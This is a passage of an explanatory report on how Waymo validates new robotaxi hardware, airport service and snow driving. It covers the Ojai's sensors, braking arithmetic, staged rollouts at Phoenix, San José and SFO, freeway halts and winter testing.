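| Estimated cost of the finished vehicle | About $200,000 | About $125,000 |

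The Next Web's *Waymo’s new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build, harder to break* and InsideEVs' *Waymo Says Its Next-Gen Ojai Robotaxis Are Ready For Prime Time* both give the Ojai's sensor counts. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo launches services with cheaper robotaxis in Los Angeles* (2026) lists five lidars instead of four. Four is more likely, because The Next Web also reported a 42% cut in the total number of sensors. Going from 40 sensors to 23 is a 42.5% cut, but a fifth lidar would make it 40%. The costs are estimates by the bank Morgan Stanley. A saving of $75,000 per vehicle gives Waymo a strong reason to move its service to the Ojai quickly.

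Waymo says its new camera system outperforms the old one with less than half as many cameras, thanks to a 17-megapixel image sensor. This is plausible, since if all 13 cameras use that sensor, they capture 221 megapixels in total, and 29 cameras of 8 megapixels each would capture 232. But with fewer cameras, one that fails or gets covered in mud can take away more of the view. Waymo fits cleaning systems and relies on lidar and radar where a camera's view is limited, so it has to test those combinations with sensors blocked.

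The Next Web reports that the new system can identify objects up to 500 metres (about 1,640 feet) away in darkness. Before the freeway launch, Waymo's engineers had put the range of its existing cars at about 900 feet. The two figures may not be comparable, because detecting an object is easier than identifying it.

Nearly all the evidence that the new sensors perform better comes from Waymo. Reporters have repeated the company's claims, and Morgan Stanley's independent estimate is about money. No outside laboratory appears to have published a test of how reliably the Ojai detects a pedestrian at night or a tyre in the road.

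Waymo's safety comparison with human drivers doesn't measure the Ojai's safety either, because its data end in December 2025 and the company announced driverless operation of the Ojai only in February 2026. In that announcement, Waymo called the sixth-generation Driver the product of nearly 200 million driverless miles. Those miles must have come almost entirely from older vehicles, so they are good evidence that Waymo knows how to build such a system but don't measure how the sixth-generation system performs.

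### Adapting perception to new sensors

The perception software uses neural networks, trained on labelled recordings, to turn sensor readings into a description of the scene, such as a cyclist 60 feet ahead moving at 12 mph. A network trained on one set of cameras learns how pedestrians look from those cameras' height and angle, and at their resolution. It may become less accurate if engineers change the cameras.

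Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hyundai goes driverless in Las Vegas, but consumers face a longer road* quoted Jeon Byeong-wook, who heads an autonomous driving laboratory at the Korea Automotive Technology Institute, on why driverless and driver-assistance systems can't share models. He said that driverless vehicles carry many sensors and that "their AI models are tailored to those sensors". He was discussing systems that differ much more than Waymo's two generations do, but the same difficulty applies to Waymo's in a milder form.

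A sensor's position matters as well as its type. If a lidar is on the roof at height H above the road, and the edge of the roof is at height R and a horizontal distance e from the lidar, the roof hides the road out to a distance of eR/(H − R) from the vehicle's side. With invented dimensions of 7 feet for H, 6 for R and 3 for e, the hidden strip is 18 feet wide. Raising the lidar by six inches narrows it to 12 feet. A slightly different roof can therefore hide or reveal a small child. Waymo uses short-range lidars to measure distances close to the vehicle, and it has to check their coverage again on every new vehicle body.

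Small alignment errors matter too, particularly for distant objects. A sensor that points half a degree off its assumed direction misplaces an object 300 feet away by about 2.6 feet. At 900 feet, the error is nearly 8 feet, enough to make a stopped truck appear to be in the wrong lane. A misalignment could therefore be dangerous on a freeway even if it is harmless at the shorter distances that matter on a residential street.

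Engineers can build on their work with the old sensors. A common approach is to keep training the existing network on a smaller set of recordings from the new sensors. Engineers can also put both sets of sensors on one car and use the old set's detections to label the new recordings. In simulation, they can rebuild a previously recorded street in three dimensions and calculate what a sensor in the new position would have picked up. However, this can't recover anything the old sensors missed, such as a person hidden behind a parked van.

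Whichever method they use, engineers need to compare the old and new systems on the same scenes, broken down by distance, lighting and type of object. Average performance could improve even if the new system were worse at detecting wheelchair users, who appear in few recordings. Waymo says only that it can reconfigure its sensors and "generalize our AI" for each vehicle. It has not explained which methods it uses or how it decides that a model has adapted well enough.

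The planning software, which decides where to drive and how fast, should carry over more easily because it works largely from the perception system's description of the scene. But it may do worse if the new perception system detects a cyclist a quarter of a second later than the old one did, so Waymo has to test the two together.

The computer is easier to check without driving. Waymo has moved more of the processing onto chips it designed, and a program can run at a different speed on a different chip. Engineers can feed the same recordings to the old and new computers and compare the results and delays. An extra tenth of a second of delay adds less than 4 feet of travel at 25 mph but nearly 10 feet at 65 mph.

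The microphones that pick up sirens need road tests at speed, because wind noise depends on the vehicle's shape. Waymo says it placed them around the roof dome partly to reduce this noise.

### Brakes, backups and doors

A car travelling at speed v that slows at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. If the software is designed for firm braking at 0.3 g and a heavier vehicle slows 10% less than that, the vehicle needs an extra 8 feet to stop from 25 mph and an extra 52 feet from 65 mph, nearly seven times as much. A vehicle could therefore stop well enough in the city and still need more work before it drove at freeway speed.

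Engineers have to measure how the new vehicle responds to braking and steering commands, both when it is empty and when it carries four passengers and their luggage. They can do most of this on a closed course. Until they put the measurements into the simulator, the simulated Ojai will stop like a Jaguar, and even millions of simulated miles could produce the wrong results for close calls.

Waymo also claims that the new Driver has the same safety-critical backups as the old one, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Waymo Unveils Sixth-Generation Robotaxi With Geely Zeekr EV*, which covered the company's presentation of the hardware in August 2024. The Ojai still needs a second braking system, and Waymo has experience designing one, but the parts, wiring and power supply are new. Engineers need to cut the power, disconnect a computer and disable the main brakes in the new vehicle to find out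 whether its backups work.

The Next Web reported that the Ojai has a removable steering wheel. That suits a vehicle meant to run without a driver, but a specialist can supervise only while the wheel is in place. If Waymo removed the wheels, it would have to refit them or use other vehicles whenever a failure called for more supervised testing.

Size is probably a smaller concern. Waymo told the Los Angeles Times that the Ojai is only 1% larger than the I-PACE, although it looks bulkier. Evidence from the I-PACE about keeping within a lane or fitting through a gap should therefore mostly still apply. But the 1% figure doesn't account for shape, and a taller, boxier vehicle may catch more crosswind at speed.

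The Ojai's doors slide, so a passenger can't swing one into a passing cyclist but could still step into the cycle lane. A sliding door also has to stop if a hand or a bag is in the way. Employees and their guests can test most of this in ordinary use, as long as they include people who use wheelchairs, carry children or are in a hurry.

### The Ojai's route to the public

Waymo and Zeekr announced their partnership in 2021. By August 2024, the sixth-generation hardware had covered thousands of miles on public roads and millions in simulation, according to Drive Tesla Canada. *Waymo Unveils Updated 'Ojai' Robotaxi Minivan Built In Collaboration With Zeekr* (Shaikh, 2026) reported in January 2026 on tests of the Ojai in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Las Vegas. Specialists were presumably at the wheel for most of that testing, because Waymo did not announce driverless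 operation until the following month. Waymo has not said how many supervised miles the Ojai drove.

In February, Waymo said it was starting driverless operation of the Ojai and would continue giving trips to employees and their guests. On 28 May, it opened free rides to selected members of the public in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, using about 100 vehicles. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Deploy Robotaxi Built With Zeekr to Expand Public Rides* (2026) reported that these rides had no human supervision. Waymo's *Same Driver, new vehicle* described them as the first public trips in the Ojai, so members of the public never rode in it with a specialist present.

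On 19 August, Waymo opened the Ojai to all riders in the three areas, according to Engadget's *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*. This was about six months after the driverless announcement. By then Waymo had about 300 Ojais in commercial service, according to AutoTechInsight's *Waymo opens Ojai robo-taxi to all riders in three US markets* (2026). Waymo would match riders with whichever was nearby, an Ojai or a Jaguar, and planned to let them choose later, according to Lewinsky's *Waymo Opens Zeekr Ojai Robotaxi to All US Riders*.

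Waymo used riders' comments from the twelve weeks of free rides to "refine the Ojai experience", according to a spokesperson quoted in ABC15's *Waymo opens next-generation Ojai robotaxis to all riders in the Valley*. That sounds more like a trial of the cabin than of the driving. Waymo no doubt also watched how the vehicles drove, but removing the specialist months earlier was the more important safety decision.

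Waymo also had a legal reason not to charge for Ojai rides in California. In its application to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), the company said the Ojai would join its paid driverless service once the commission approved the filing. Waymo applied on 28 January, and commission staff suspended the request until 27 June for further review, according to CPUC's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status*. The commission issued its decision letter on 14 August, five days before the paid launch (CPUC, 2026).

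The review took six and a half months, but Waymo had asked for a larger service area in the same filing, so it isn't clear how much of that time was due to the vehicle. Arizona doesn't require separate approval for a new model, but Waymo still limited the Ojai to selected riders in Phoenix until the same day. It may have needed the time to collect feedback and build more vehicles, or it may have preferred to launch in all three areas at once.

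A fleet of 300 can collect a useful record of minor crashes fairly quickly. If each Ojai drives 150 miles a day, the fleet covers 45,000 miles a day and reaches 3 million in a little over two months. The fleet would take about 18 years to drive the 300 million miles needed to show that its death rate is no worse than the human average, even if nobody died. Waymo expected to have thousands of Ojais by the end of 2026, which would shorten the wait considerably but expose many more people to the vehicle before the evidence was complete.

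### The earlier move from the Pacifica to the Jaguar

Waymo had changed vehicles before. Its first public driverless service used Chrysler Pacifica minivans with the fourth-generation Driver, and it later replaced them with the Jaguar I-PACE and the fifth-generation Driver. The Next Web says the Jaguar became Waymo's main robotaxi in 2020, which seems too early. Waymo introduced the fifth-generation Driver that year, but the public in the Phoenix suburbs was still riding in the minivans in 2022. Waymo retired the Pacifica in 2023.

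San Francisco is a convenient place to compare the two moves, because both the Jaguar and the Ojai passed through the same stages there.

| Stage in San Francisco | Jaguar I-PACE | Ojai |
|---|---|---|
| Selected public riders, specialist at the wheel | August 2021 | None |
| Driverless, employees | March 2022 | Announced February 2026 |
| Driverless, selected public riders | By December 2022 | 28 May 2026 |
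| Driverless, everyone | June 2024 | 19 August 2026 |

The Jaguar took 27 months to go from carrying employees to carrying anyone, compared with about six for the Ojai. The most obvious explanation is that San Francisco was new to Waymo in 2022. Waymo was changing the vehicle, the sensors and the city at once, and its only driverless public service was in the much quieter suburbs of Phoenix. By 2026 it knew San Francisco's streets well, so a surprising result was more likely to come from the vehicle.

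Regulation also explains some of the difference. The utilities commission did not approve paid driverless rides across San Francisco until August 2023. By the time the Ojai arrived, the state had years of experience with Waymo's service.

The gap is much smaller when measured from when Waymo presented the hardware. Waymo took about two years to go from presenting the fifth-generation Driver to offering driverless employee rides in San Francisco, and about a year and a half with the sixth. Most of the time saved came after Waymo had already removed the specialist. This is consistent with Waymo having become quicker at opening a service to the public, but it is weaker evidence that new hardware has become much easier to validate.

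### The IONIQ 5 is still at the supervised stage

Waymo and Hyundai announced their partnership in October 2024. In *From the road* (2026), published on 8 July, Waymo said its growing fleet of IONIQ 5s had begun driving autonomously with specialists present. Adding the IONIQ 5 was a narrower change than either of the previous two, because the Ojai had already introduced the sixth-generation Driver. If Waymo keeps the same sensors and computer, it can reuse its tests of those parts and focus on testing their new positions, the Hyundai's brakes and steering, and its conventional doors.

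Even so, Waymo put specialists in the Hyundai five months after taking them out of the Ojai, rather than going straight to driverless operation. This is the clearest sign that Waymo treats a different car body as enough reason to bring specialists back.

Waymo doesn't appear to have announced any driverless trips in the IONIQ 5 since then. In the autumn, *Hyundai Ioniq 5*, a French report by Laurence on the car's appearance at a motor show, still described it as being tested in the United States before a gradual introduction. Hyundai's chief executive, José Muñoz, has promised to build "tens of thousands" of vehicles for Waymo at the company's plant in Georgia, according to the Greek motoring magazine 4troxoi's *Στροφή στα ρομποταξί για τη Hyundai*. At that scale, a fault in how the Driver works with the Hyundai could affect far more cars than were in the Ojai fleet in August.

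Motional, a self-driving company in the Hyundai group, already runs the IONIQ 5 without a driver, in a service it opened in Las Vegas through Uber on 2 December 2026. It had run a pilot with safety operators since 2022 and logged more than a million test miles, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor's Motional begins commercial service of robotaxi in Las Vegas* (2026).

Motional's million miles show that an IONIQ 5 can be a driverless car, but not that Waymo's Driver can drive one safely. Both companies start with the same model of car, so Hyundai's data on crash protection, braking and the battery are relevant to both. But Motional's version has more than 30 sensors, according to Korea JoongAng Daily, and runs different software.

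### Waymo clears a vehicle and a road together

Waymo had satisfied itself that a Jaguar could drive on freeways without a specialist, and later that an Ojai could drive on city streets without one. It did not treat those two decisions as permission for an Ojai to drive on freeways without a specialist.

| Vehicle | Driverless on surface streets | Driverless on freeways |
|---|---|---|
| Jaguar I-PACE, fifth generation | Open to the public | Open to the public from November 2025, halted in November 2026 |
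| Ojai, sixth generation | Open to everyone in three areas from August 2026 | Not capable in mid-2026, and no later clearance announced |
| IONIQ 5, sixth generation | None announced, supervised since July 2026 | None announced |

This caution makes sense because a small error in a new vehicle's braking or alignment has larger consequences at 65 mph. The Jaguar's freeway results and the Ojai's city results therefore can't fully show how the Ojai will perform on freeways. But three vehicles on two kinds of road in dry, wet and snowy weather make 18 combinations, and Waymo can't collect millions of miles in each. It has to decide which results it can infer from the others.

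Better sensors on the sixth-generation Driver wouldn't fix every cause of the freeway incidents. In its recall filing, Waymo blamed some of them on software that gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. The new sensors might help a vehicle recognise a closed lane, and the Los Angeles Times wrote in May that the new Driver was meant to fix the problems with flooded roads and construction zones.

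It is uncertain whether the Ojai has since become capable of driverless freeway trips. Waymo's second recall over closed freeway lanes, in November, covered sixth-generation vehicles, so some of them may have been able to drive on freeways by themselves by then. Alternatively, Waymo may have included them as a precaution because they were due to receive the same software.

The places where Waymo offered freeway rides don't show whether the Ojai was cleared for freeways. Potter reported that Waymo had driverless service in 15 metropolitan areas in November but offered freeway rides in only five. San Diego was not one of the five, and its first cars were Ojais, according to ABC 10News' *Waymo is here in San Diego*. The lack of freeway rides there could mean that the Ojai had no freeway clearance, but Waymo has usually started with only surface streets in new cities.

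Waymo is willing to bring a fairly new vehicle to a new city, as it did in San Diego. *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch* (Aere, 2026) includes a photograph of an Ojai parked in the city's Balboa Park on 20 August, the day after the model's general release elsewhere. In London, where traffic keeps to the left, the company plans to begin with Jaguars, Laurence reported. Waymo may want to use the vehicle it knows best on its least familiar roads so that failures are easier to trace, but vehicle supply and British approval rules might also explain the choice.

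Under California law, a company whose permit covers both the Ojai and freeways can run the Ojai on freeways without another amendment. So until the DMV banned driverless freeway operation in November, the separate check on an Ojai at 65 mph was probably Waymo's own decision. Waymo has not published what the vehicle must do to pass.

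## Why does an airport need its own stages?

An airport's kerbs are busier and more tightly controlled than ordinary streets, which gives a robotaxi company something new to test. The airport's owner can also refuse to let the cars in, so the company may have to complete testing stages it wouldn't have chosen. Waymo has opened service at several airports, and the process is best documented at Phoenix Sky Harbor, San José and San Francisco. Of these, only San Francisco is known to have made supervised driving a condition of entry.

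### What the kerb adds

Airport terminals are difficult for driverless cars because many people and vehicles do unusual things in a small space, though cars move slowly there, so a crash is less likely to kill someone than one on a freeway. Waymo's *Making air travel more convenient at Phoenix Sky Harbor Airport* (2022) describes the company's plans to train its perception software on pedestrians carrying different kinds of luggage and to learn how other road users behave at an airport. A traveller half hidden by a loaded trolley may not look much like pedestrians recorded on a suburban street.

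Stopping times are short as well. Waymo usually waits up to five minutes for a rider, but airport regulations allow only four at the Sky Harbor terminals, according to Waymo's *Phoenix airport service*. If a stretch of kerb has ten spaces and each car uses one for four minutes, the kerb can handle 150 pickups an hour. A car stuck in a space for half an hour would displace seven or eight of those pickups, and one stuck in the exit lane could hold up everyone.

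Mark Gruberg, who has driven taxis for about 40 years, said in CBS News' *Waymo launches robotaxi service to San Francisco International Airport* that any one car "can paralyze the airport entrances and exits" if it is in the wrong place at the wrong time. Gruberg competes with Waymo, but his concern is reasonable because an empty car has nobody aboard to move it.

At many terminals, one road runs above another. A satellite receiver works poorly under a concrete deck, and the arrivals and departures roads can have the same latitude and longitude. Waymo's cars also use sensors and maps to locate themselves, but engineers still have to map each level and check that the car identifies the right one. The rider's phone may also get the level wrong, so a fixed meeting point helps. At Sky Harbor it is the outer kerb on level 1, by south door 8.

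Officers often direct airport traffic by hand, and Waymo's second recall of November 2026 showed that its cars did not always handle this properly. By then the cars had been using Sky Harbor's terminal kerbs for nearly three years. Either the airport stages had not exposed the fault or Waymo had not recognised how serious it was.

Security rules are another complication because American airports generally forbid drivers to leave a car unattended at the terminal, and a robotaxi waiting for its passenger has nobody for an officer to question. Gruberg argued that a human driver might also notice a threat and stop it. That is possible, but supervised test drives would provide little evidence about it because they have a human in the car.

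### Three airports, three sequences

| Airport and date | Who rode | Who was at the wheel | Pickup point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, from May 2022 | Employees | Specialist | 44th Street Sky Train station |
| Phoenix, 1 November 2022 | Trusted Testers, on paid trips | Specialist | 44th Street station |
| Phoenix, 16 December 2022 | Anyone | Nobody | 44th Street station |
| Phoenix, December 2023 | Selected riders, 10 pm to 6 am | Nobody | Terminals 3 and 4 |
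| Phoenix, 27 August 2024 | Anyone, at all hours | Nobody | Terminals 3 and 4 |
| San José, planned for autumn 2025 | Employees | Nobody | Not stated for this stage |
| San José, 12 November 2025 | The public | Nobody | Terminals A and B |
| San Francisco, after the permit of September 2025 | No passengers | Specialist | Designated airport roads |
| San Francisco, before 29 January 2026 | Waymo and airport staff | Nobody | Not stated for this stage |
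| San Francisco, 29 January 2026 | Selected riders | Nobody | Rental Car Center |

In Phoenix, Waymo avoided the airport terminals for the first 19 months. It started at a station on the Sky Train, the airport's free rail link, and later announced a second pickup point on the same line (Waymo, 2023). Passengers had to take a train to reach their car, but Waymo could learn the airport's roads without competing for space at the terminals.

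When Waymo moved to the terminals, its cars had no safety monitor from the outset, according to IoT World Today's *Waymo Offers Self-Driving Taxi Curbside Service at Phoenix Airport*. Waymo instead limited the service to selected riders at night while it continued to test what Queen Creek Sun Times called a complex driving environment. Limiting the hours lowers the risk without putting anyone behind the wheel, but driving on quiet nights does little to prepare the cars for the morning rush.

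Employees filled some of that gap. By June 2024, they could use the terminal kerbs at any hour, while the public was still restricted to nights (Waymo, 2024). Waymo opened the kerbs to everyone around the clock that August. By then it had given nearly 100,000 rides to and from the airport, according to Waymo's *Announcements*, a page of service updates. That total overstates the evidence from the terminal kerbs, because tens of thousands of those rides dated from before the terminal service and many of the rest presumably also used the train stations.

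San José went much faster. On 4 September 2025, San José Mineta International Airport (2025) announced that Waymo had permission to operate commercially at its terminals, starting with fully autonomous tests carrying Waymo employees. The public could ride 69 days later. The airport did not mention a specialist stage. However, Dorsey (2025), in *Waymo to offer commercial robotaxi services at San Jose airport*, quoted the city's mayor as saying that the cars were "in testing right now" and that he hoped they would become fully autonomous. The mayor may have meant supervised tests elsewhere in San José.

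Mookie Patel, San José's aviation director, credited the airport's simple layout (San José Mineta International Airport, 2025). That explanation is plausible because San José served nearly 12 million passengers in 2024, compared with more than 44 million at Sky Harbor in 2022. However, Patel also had a reason to emphasize simplicity, since the airport's slogan is "Fly Simple". Waymo could also draw on almost two years of experience at Sky Harbor's terminals.

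At San Francisco International Airport (SFO), Waymo needed the mayor's approval even to map the roads, which it received in March 2025. The mapping took 30 days, according to ABC7 News' *Waymo set to bring robotaxi services to SFO*. The City of San Francisco's *Mayor Lurie Takes Key Step Toward Launching Waymo at SFO* then announced a Testing and Operations Pilot Permit with three phases. The cars would first drive with a specialist, then carry Waymo employees and designated airport staff without one, and finally carry paying customers.

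In its own announcement on 16 September, Waymo wrote that it would prepare in phases, "beginning with employee testing soon", and planned to start pickups at SFO's Kiss & Fly area (Waymo, 2025). Anyone who read only that sentence could easily have missed that the permit required supervised driving first.

In January, San Francisco International Airport's *Waymo Approved to Begin Passenger Service at SFO* (2026) announced the start of the final phase and named the Rental Car Center as the pickup point. The airport did not explain the change of location or say when the specialists had left the cars. Waymo said it planned to serve the terminals later.

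### Who asked for the specialists

In Phoenix, the supervised stage appears to have been Waymo's idea. Arizona did not require one, and Waymo had said in advance that it would remove the supervising specialist within weeks. Phoenix Sky Harbor International Airport (2022) also attributed the removal to Waymo and did not mention any condition of its own.

Opening the terminals gradually seems to have suited both Waymo, which wanted to test a harder environment, and the airport, which wanted to see how the cars fitted in. Chad Makovsky, the airport's aviation director, said the first year of service had helped the airport "develop confidence in the technology", according to ABC15. According to an airport spokesperson in *Phoenix airport becomes first to offer 24-hour AV transport* (Andrews, 2024), the phases gradually raised the share of trips that could use the terminal kerb.

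San Francisco made the specialist and staff-only phases part of the permit, and ABC7 News reported that Waymo had to pass both. Without that requirement, Waymo might well have followed the same order, since it usually enters a new domain this way. But it might also have skipped the supervised phase, because it already had years of driverless experience on the city's streets and had operated without a specialist at Sky Harbor's terminals.

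California's utilities commission apparently asked only for notice. Mari Davidson, a Waymo lawyer, sent it a letter about each Californian airport, citing condition 11 of the company's operating certificate: *Notice of Waymo passenger service operations at San José Mineta International Airport* (Davidson, 2025) and *Notice of Waymo Operation at San Francisco International Airport* (Davidson, 2025). In both, she told the commission that the airport had authorised Waymo's service, but she did not mention specialists or test results. She sent the San Francisco letter four months before the public could ride there.

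| Stage | Who seems to have wanted it | What it could test |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, specialist at the wheel | Waymo | Driving, boarding with luggage and riders' reactions |
| Phoenix, terminals at night | Waymo and the airport | Driverless kerb operations at quiet times |
| San José, employees | Probably Waymo, with the airport's agreement | Driverless kerb operations |
| San Francisco, specialist at the wheel | The airport | Driving on airport roads, but not boarding |
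| San Francisco, Waymo and airport staff | The airport | Driverless kerb operations and the airport's confidence in them |

None of these stages was mainly a test of public acceptance. Trusted Testers in Phoenix could comment on the service, but the riders in SFO's second phase all worked for Waymo or the airport. Carrying airport staff gave the airport a chance to try the service before approving the next phase.

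San Francisco owns the airport, so it could set its own conditions for Waymo there, even though local governments can't block the company on ordinary streets. *Waymo is finally starting passenger trips at SFO* (Hawkins, 2026) describes more than three years of "rocky negotiations" before the service opened.

This kind of outside check could be valuable, since Waymo otherwise decides for itself when most of its stages are complete. But the public can't judge how demanding the check was, because the city said the permit included safety protocols and data reporting requirements without specifying what Waymo had to report or what result would have counted as a failure. The San José and Phoenix airports did not mention reporting requirements in their announcements.

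### Shorter than freeways, with an exception

Waymo took less than ten weeks at San José's airport and about four and a half months at SFO to go from getting permission to carrying public riders. By comparison, it limited driverless freeway rides to its employees and their guests for at least nine and a half months, and took about six months to open the driverless Ojai to everyone.

Lower speeds explain much of the difference, because some mistakes that would be too dangerous on a freeway are tolerable at an airport. An airport is also small enough for a company to practise the same manoeuvre repeatedly. If 20 cars each visited the kerb ten times a day, they would make 3,000 visits in 15 days. If none of those visits failed, the company could rule out a failure rate above one in 1,000 with about 95% confidence.

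Those 15 days might not include the year's busiest. SFO's restricted phases lasted from September to late January, so Waymo could test there over Thanksgiving and Christmas before it opened the service to the public. San José opened to the public two weeks before Thanksgiving, so Waymo carried paying passengers during its first holiday rush there.

Phoenix Sky Harbor, the first airport Waymo served, is the exception. Waymo took about seven months to remove the specialist and 27 months to go from its first airport drives to terminal service for everyone at all hours. The public could use the train stations for most of that time, so the long process delayed a more convenient pickup rather than the whole airport service.

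### When the freeway closes

Permission to serve an airport is less useful if the cars can't get there quickly. SFO is beside US 101, about 13 miles south of downtown San Francisco. In 2023, a YouTuber raced two cars across Phoenix, one by freeway and one by surface streets. At their average speeds, a 13-mile trip would take 16 minutes by freeway and 34 by surface streets. The times for a real trip to SFO would differ, but an 18-minute delay could make someone miss a flight. The slower trip would also occupy the car for about twice as long, leaving fewer cars for other riders.

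When Waymo stopped freeway rides in May 2026, its app began showing much longer trips on local roads (Hawkins, 2026, *Waymo suspends freeway driving amid safety concerns*). News reports differed on what this meant for airports. ABC7 News reported that freeway travel, "including rides to the airport", was unavailable (2026, *Waymo pauses freeway rides to improve response in construction zones*). SFist (2026) said people couldn't take a Waymo to SFO that holiday weekend, "at least not via any freeway". Waymo said its street service would continue (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety*), so slower airport trips probably remained possible.

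Waymo and the Bay Area airports had promoted the new service as a way to move visitors during the 2026 World Cup, which ran from 11 June to 19 July. But Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, reported on 30 July that the cars would be back on Bay Area freeways within days, so most visitors had left before the general freeway service returned.

The November halt caused the same problem. Automated-vehicle safety researcher Philip Koopman said that losing highways was "a real problem for the airport business", which he considered a huge fraction of Waymo's potential value, WFTV reported. He said riders could still reach SFO on surface streets, but "it's not a lot of fun". Waymo has not said how many airport trips it lost in either halt.

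Service to other airports depends less on freeways. Waymo served Sky Harbor for nearly three years before it offered the public any freeway rides, and its San José airport trips still used some surface streets after the freeway launch. By late November 2026, it was also serving airports in San Antonio, Nashville and Las Vegas, where it had never offered freeway rides to the public. The Las Vegas airport is only a few miles from the hotels on the Strip, so a car that uses only surface streets can still be useful there.

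## What happens when snow, ice or floods reach a driverless city?

Waymo could keep its cars off a freeway or away from an airport until it was satisfied with its tests, but it can't choose when snow or floods reach a city where its cars already run with no one in the driver's seat. They sometimes arrive halfway through a trip. Human drivers also struggle in bad weather. Waymo (2019) cited a federal estimate that weather contributes to 21% of US crashes each year.

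Staying off the road is one of four things an operator can do when the weather turns.

| Response | Effect on the service | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keep driving within tested limits | Cars slow down but still carry riders | Conditions can pass the limits before anyone notices |
| Narrow the domain | Cars avoid certain roads, places or times | The forecast or the map can miss the street that floods |
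| Pause | Nobody can book a ride | Cars already on the road still have to get off it |
| Send cars out with specialists | Driving continues, usually without the public | The company needs trained people at short notice, on bad roads |

Waymo has used the first three to manage its public service. It appears to have kept the fourth for testing.

### Low grip and poor visibility

The grip of a car's tyres, μ, is the largest braking force they can produce, divided by the car's weight. The shortest braking distance from speed v is therefore v²/(2μg), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The grip values below are rough but typical, and the distances exclude how far the car travels in the time it takes to notice a hazard.

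| Surface | Assumed grip | Braking distance from 25 mph | Braking distance from 40 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry asphalt | 0.7 | 30 feet | 76 feet |
| Packed snow | 0.2 | 104 feet | 267 feet |
| Ice | 0.1 | 209 feet | 534 feet |

Slowing down helps a great deal, but to stop within 30 feet on ice, a car would have to travel at about 9 mph, which would obstruct the traffic behind it. Steering uses the same grip as braking, so a car braking as hard as it can on ice has almost no grip left to swerve. Grip also varies from wheel to wheel. If the right wheels are on ice and the left are on bare asphalt, hard braking pulls the car to the left.

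Snow makes hazards harder to detect. A snowflake can reflect a lidar's laser pulse, just as a pedestrian can. Researchers have found that falling snow causes both false detections and missed objects, according to Alaska News' *Self-driving cars are coming to Alaska to practice in the snow* (2026). Engineers can filter out isolated reflections, but a filter strong enough to remove every snowflake may also remove the few reflections from a thin or distant object. In very cold air, car exhaust condenses and can also cause false detections.

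Ice on the sensor itself is worse. Jalopnik's *Chasing Winter Storms Will Be A Frigid Nightmare For Waymo* quotes a 2022 University of Minnesota report warning that a thick layer of ice on a lidar's lens could make it lose 99% of its data. Waymo's cars also have cameras and radar, which help when one type of sensor performs badly. However, slush can coat several sensors at once, when the car also needs more distance to stop.

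When snow covers the lane markings, automated cars have to rely on maps and on the vehicles around them, according to Frances Zhu, a professor at the Colorado School of Mines (Westword's *Will Denver's Snowless Winter Affect Waymo's Rollout?*). Patchy ploughing makes this especially difficult, because drivers may follow the tyre tracks and turn three marked lanes into two. A car that follows its mapped lane could then be driving where nobody expects it. Zhu also called black ice "nearly invisible even to advanced sensors".

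### Heaters, wipers and grip estimates

Waymo keeps its sensors clear mostly by mechanical means. *Is Waymo ready for winter?* describes tiny wipers that clear snow from the rooftop lidar, and more powerful heaters for all the sensors on the sixth-generation Driver. Westword reported that Waymo has also changed how the radar tracks objects in rain and snow. Engineers can test these parts in a cold chamber without waiting for a storm.

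Keeping grip on slippery roads is a harder problem. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver*, published in October 2025, says that the company's software can tell snow, slush, ice and normal road surface apart, and that the car adjusts its speed, acceleration and braking when it detects lower traction. Alaska News reports that the cars measure traction under each wheel and will run on snow tyres.

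A car's wheels can measure grip only on the road beneath them. At 25 mph on ice, the car also has to estimate grip about 200 feet ahead, using the road's appearance, the temperature or data from another car. Waymo says that each car acts as a mobile weather station and shares its data with the rest of the city's fleet. That should work well where cars pass often. But in Denver, where about 60 cars cover 50 square miles, the first Waymo to reach an icy bridge may not detect the ice until it slips.

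*Is Waymo ready for winter?* reports that the company also claimed its existing system could handle black ice. This is compatible with Zhu's remark if "handle" means recovering from a loss of grip, which a computer may do faster than most people. The claim would be much larger if it meant spotting the ice in time to avoid it.

Engineers can practise that recovery on a closed course, where a skidding car has nothing to hit. Waymo has done this for years, and it uses simulation to continue the work in summer and to test events it could hardly plan for, such as the heavy snow that fell on New Orleans in early 2025. But grip is hard to reproduce in a simulator because it can change within a few feet or a few minutes, so simulations of an icy hill are less conclusive than tests of a heater.

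### Winter testing from Lake Tahoe to Detroit

Waymo began winter testing in 2012, when it was still a Google project, by taking modified Lexus cars to Lake Tahoe, on the border between California and Nevada. Fortune (2017) reported that it returned with Chrysler minivans in March 2017 to collect snow data for training its software.

In autumn 2017, Waymo took its cars to Michigan. Fortune (2017) reported that they would drive on public roads with a safety driver. Waymo said it wanted to assess its sensors in wet, cold conditions and teach the cars to handle skids on icy, unploughed roads. The company did not open driverless rides to the public anywhere for almost another three years, so the supervision in Michigan reflected the normal state of its technology, not special caution about snow.

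Waymo's later trips were to snowier places. It tested in Truckee, a California mountain town that gets more than 200 inches of snow in a winter, according to The Colorado Sun (2025). Waymo also spent part of the winter of 2023–24 in Buffalo, New York, and visited Michigan's Upper Peninsula. By October 2025, it had driven "tens of thousands of miles" in snow.

Waymo hasn't given a more exact figure, or said how many of those miles each generation of its hardware drove. Even 90,000 miles would be less than a thousandth of the 100 million driverless miles it cited in the same post. Waymo's pictures also showed six different snow conditions, from icy streets to well-ploughed roads. Spread evenly, 60,000 miles would give only 10,000 in each condition. Driving 10,000 miles without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about one per 3,300 miles. Waymo also hasn't said how often its specialists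 took over.

What Waymo claimed to be ready for has also changed.

| Date | Waymo's position on snow |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Collecting data and giving the cars practice, with a safety driver in Michigan |
| October 2025 | Fifth generation able to manage light snow, sixth under test for severe winters |
| November 2025 | Still validating the sixth generation for driverless operation in snow and ice |
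| September 2026 | Open to the public in Denver, with no statement on whether the cars would drive in snow |
| November 2026 | Validating with people at the wheel in snowy cities, and pausing when weather exceeds what it has validated |

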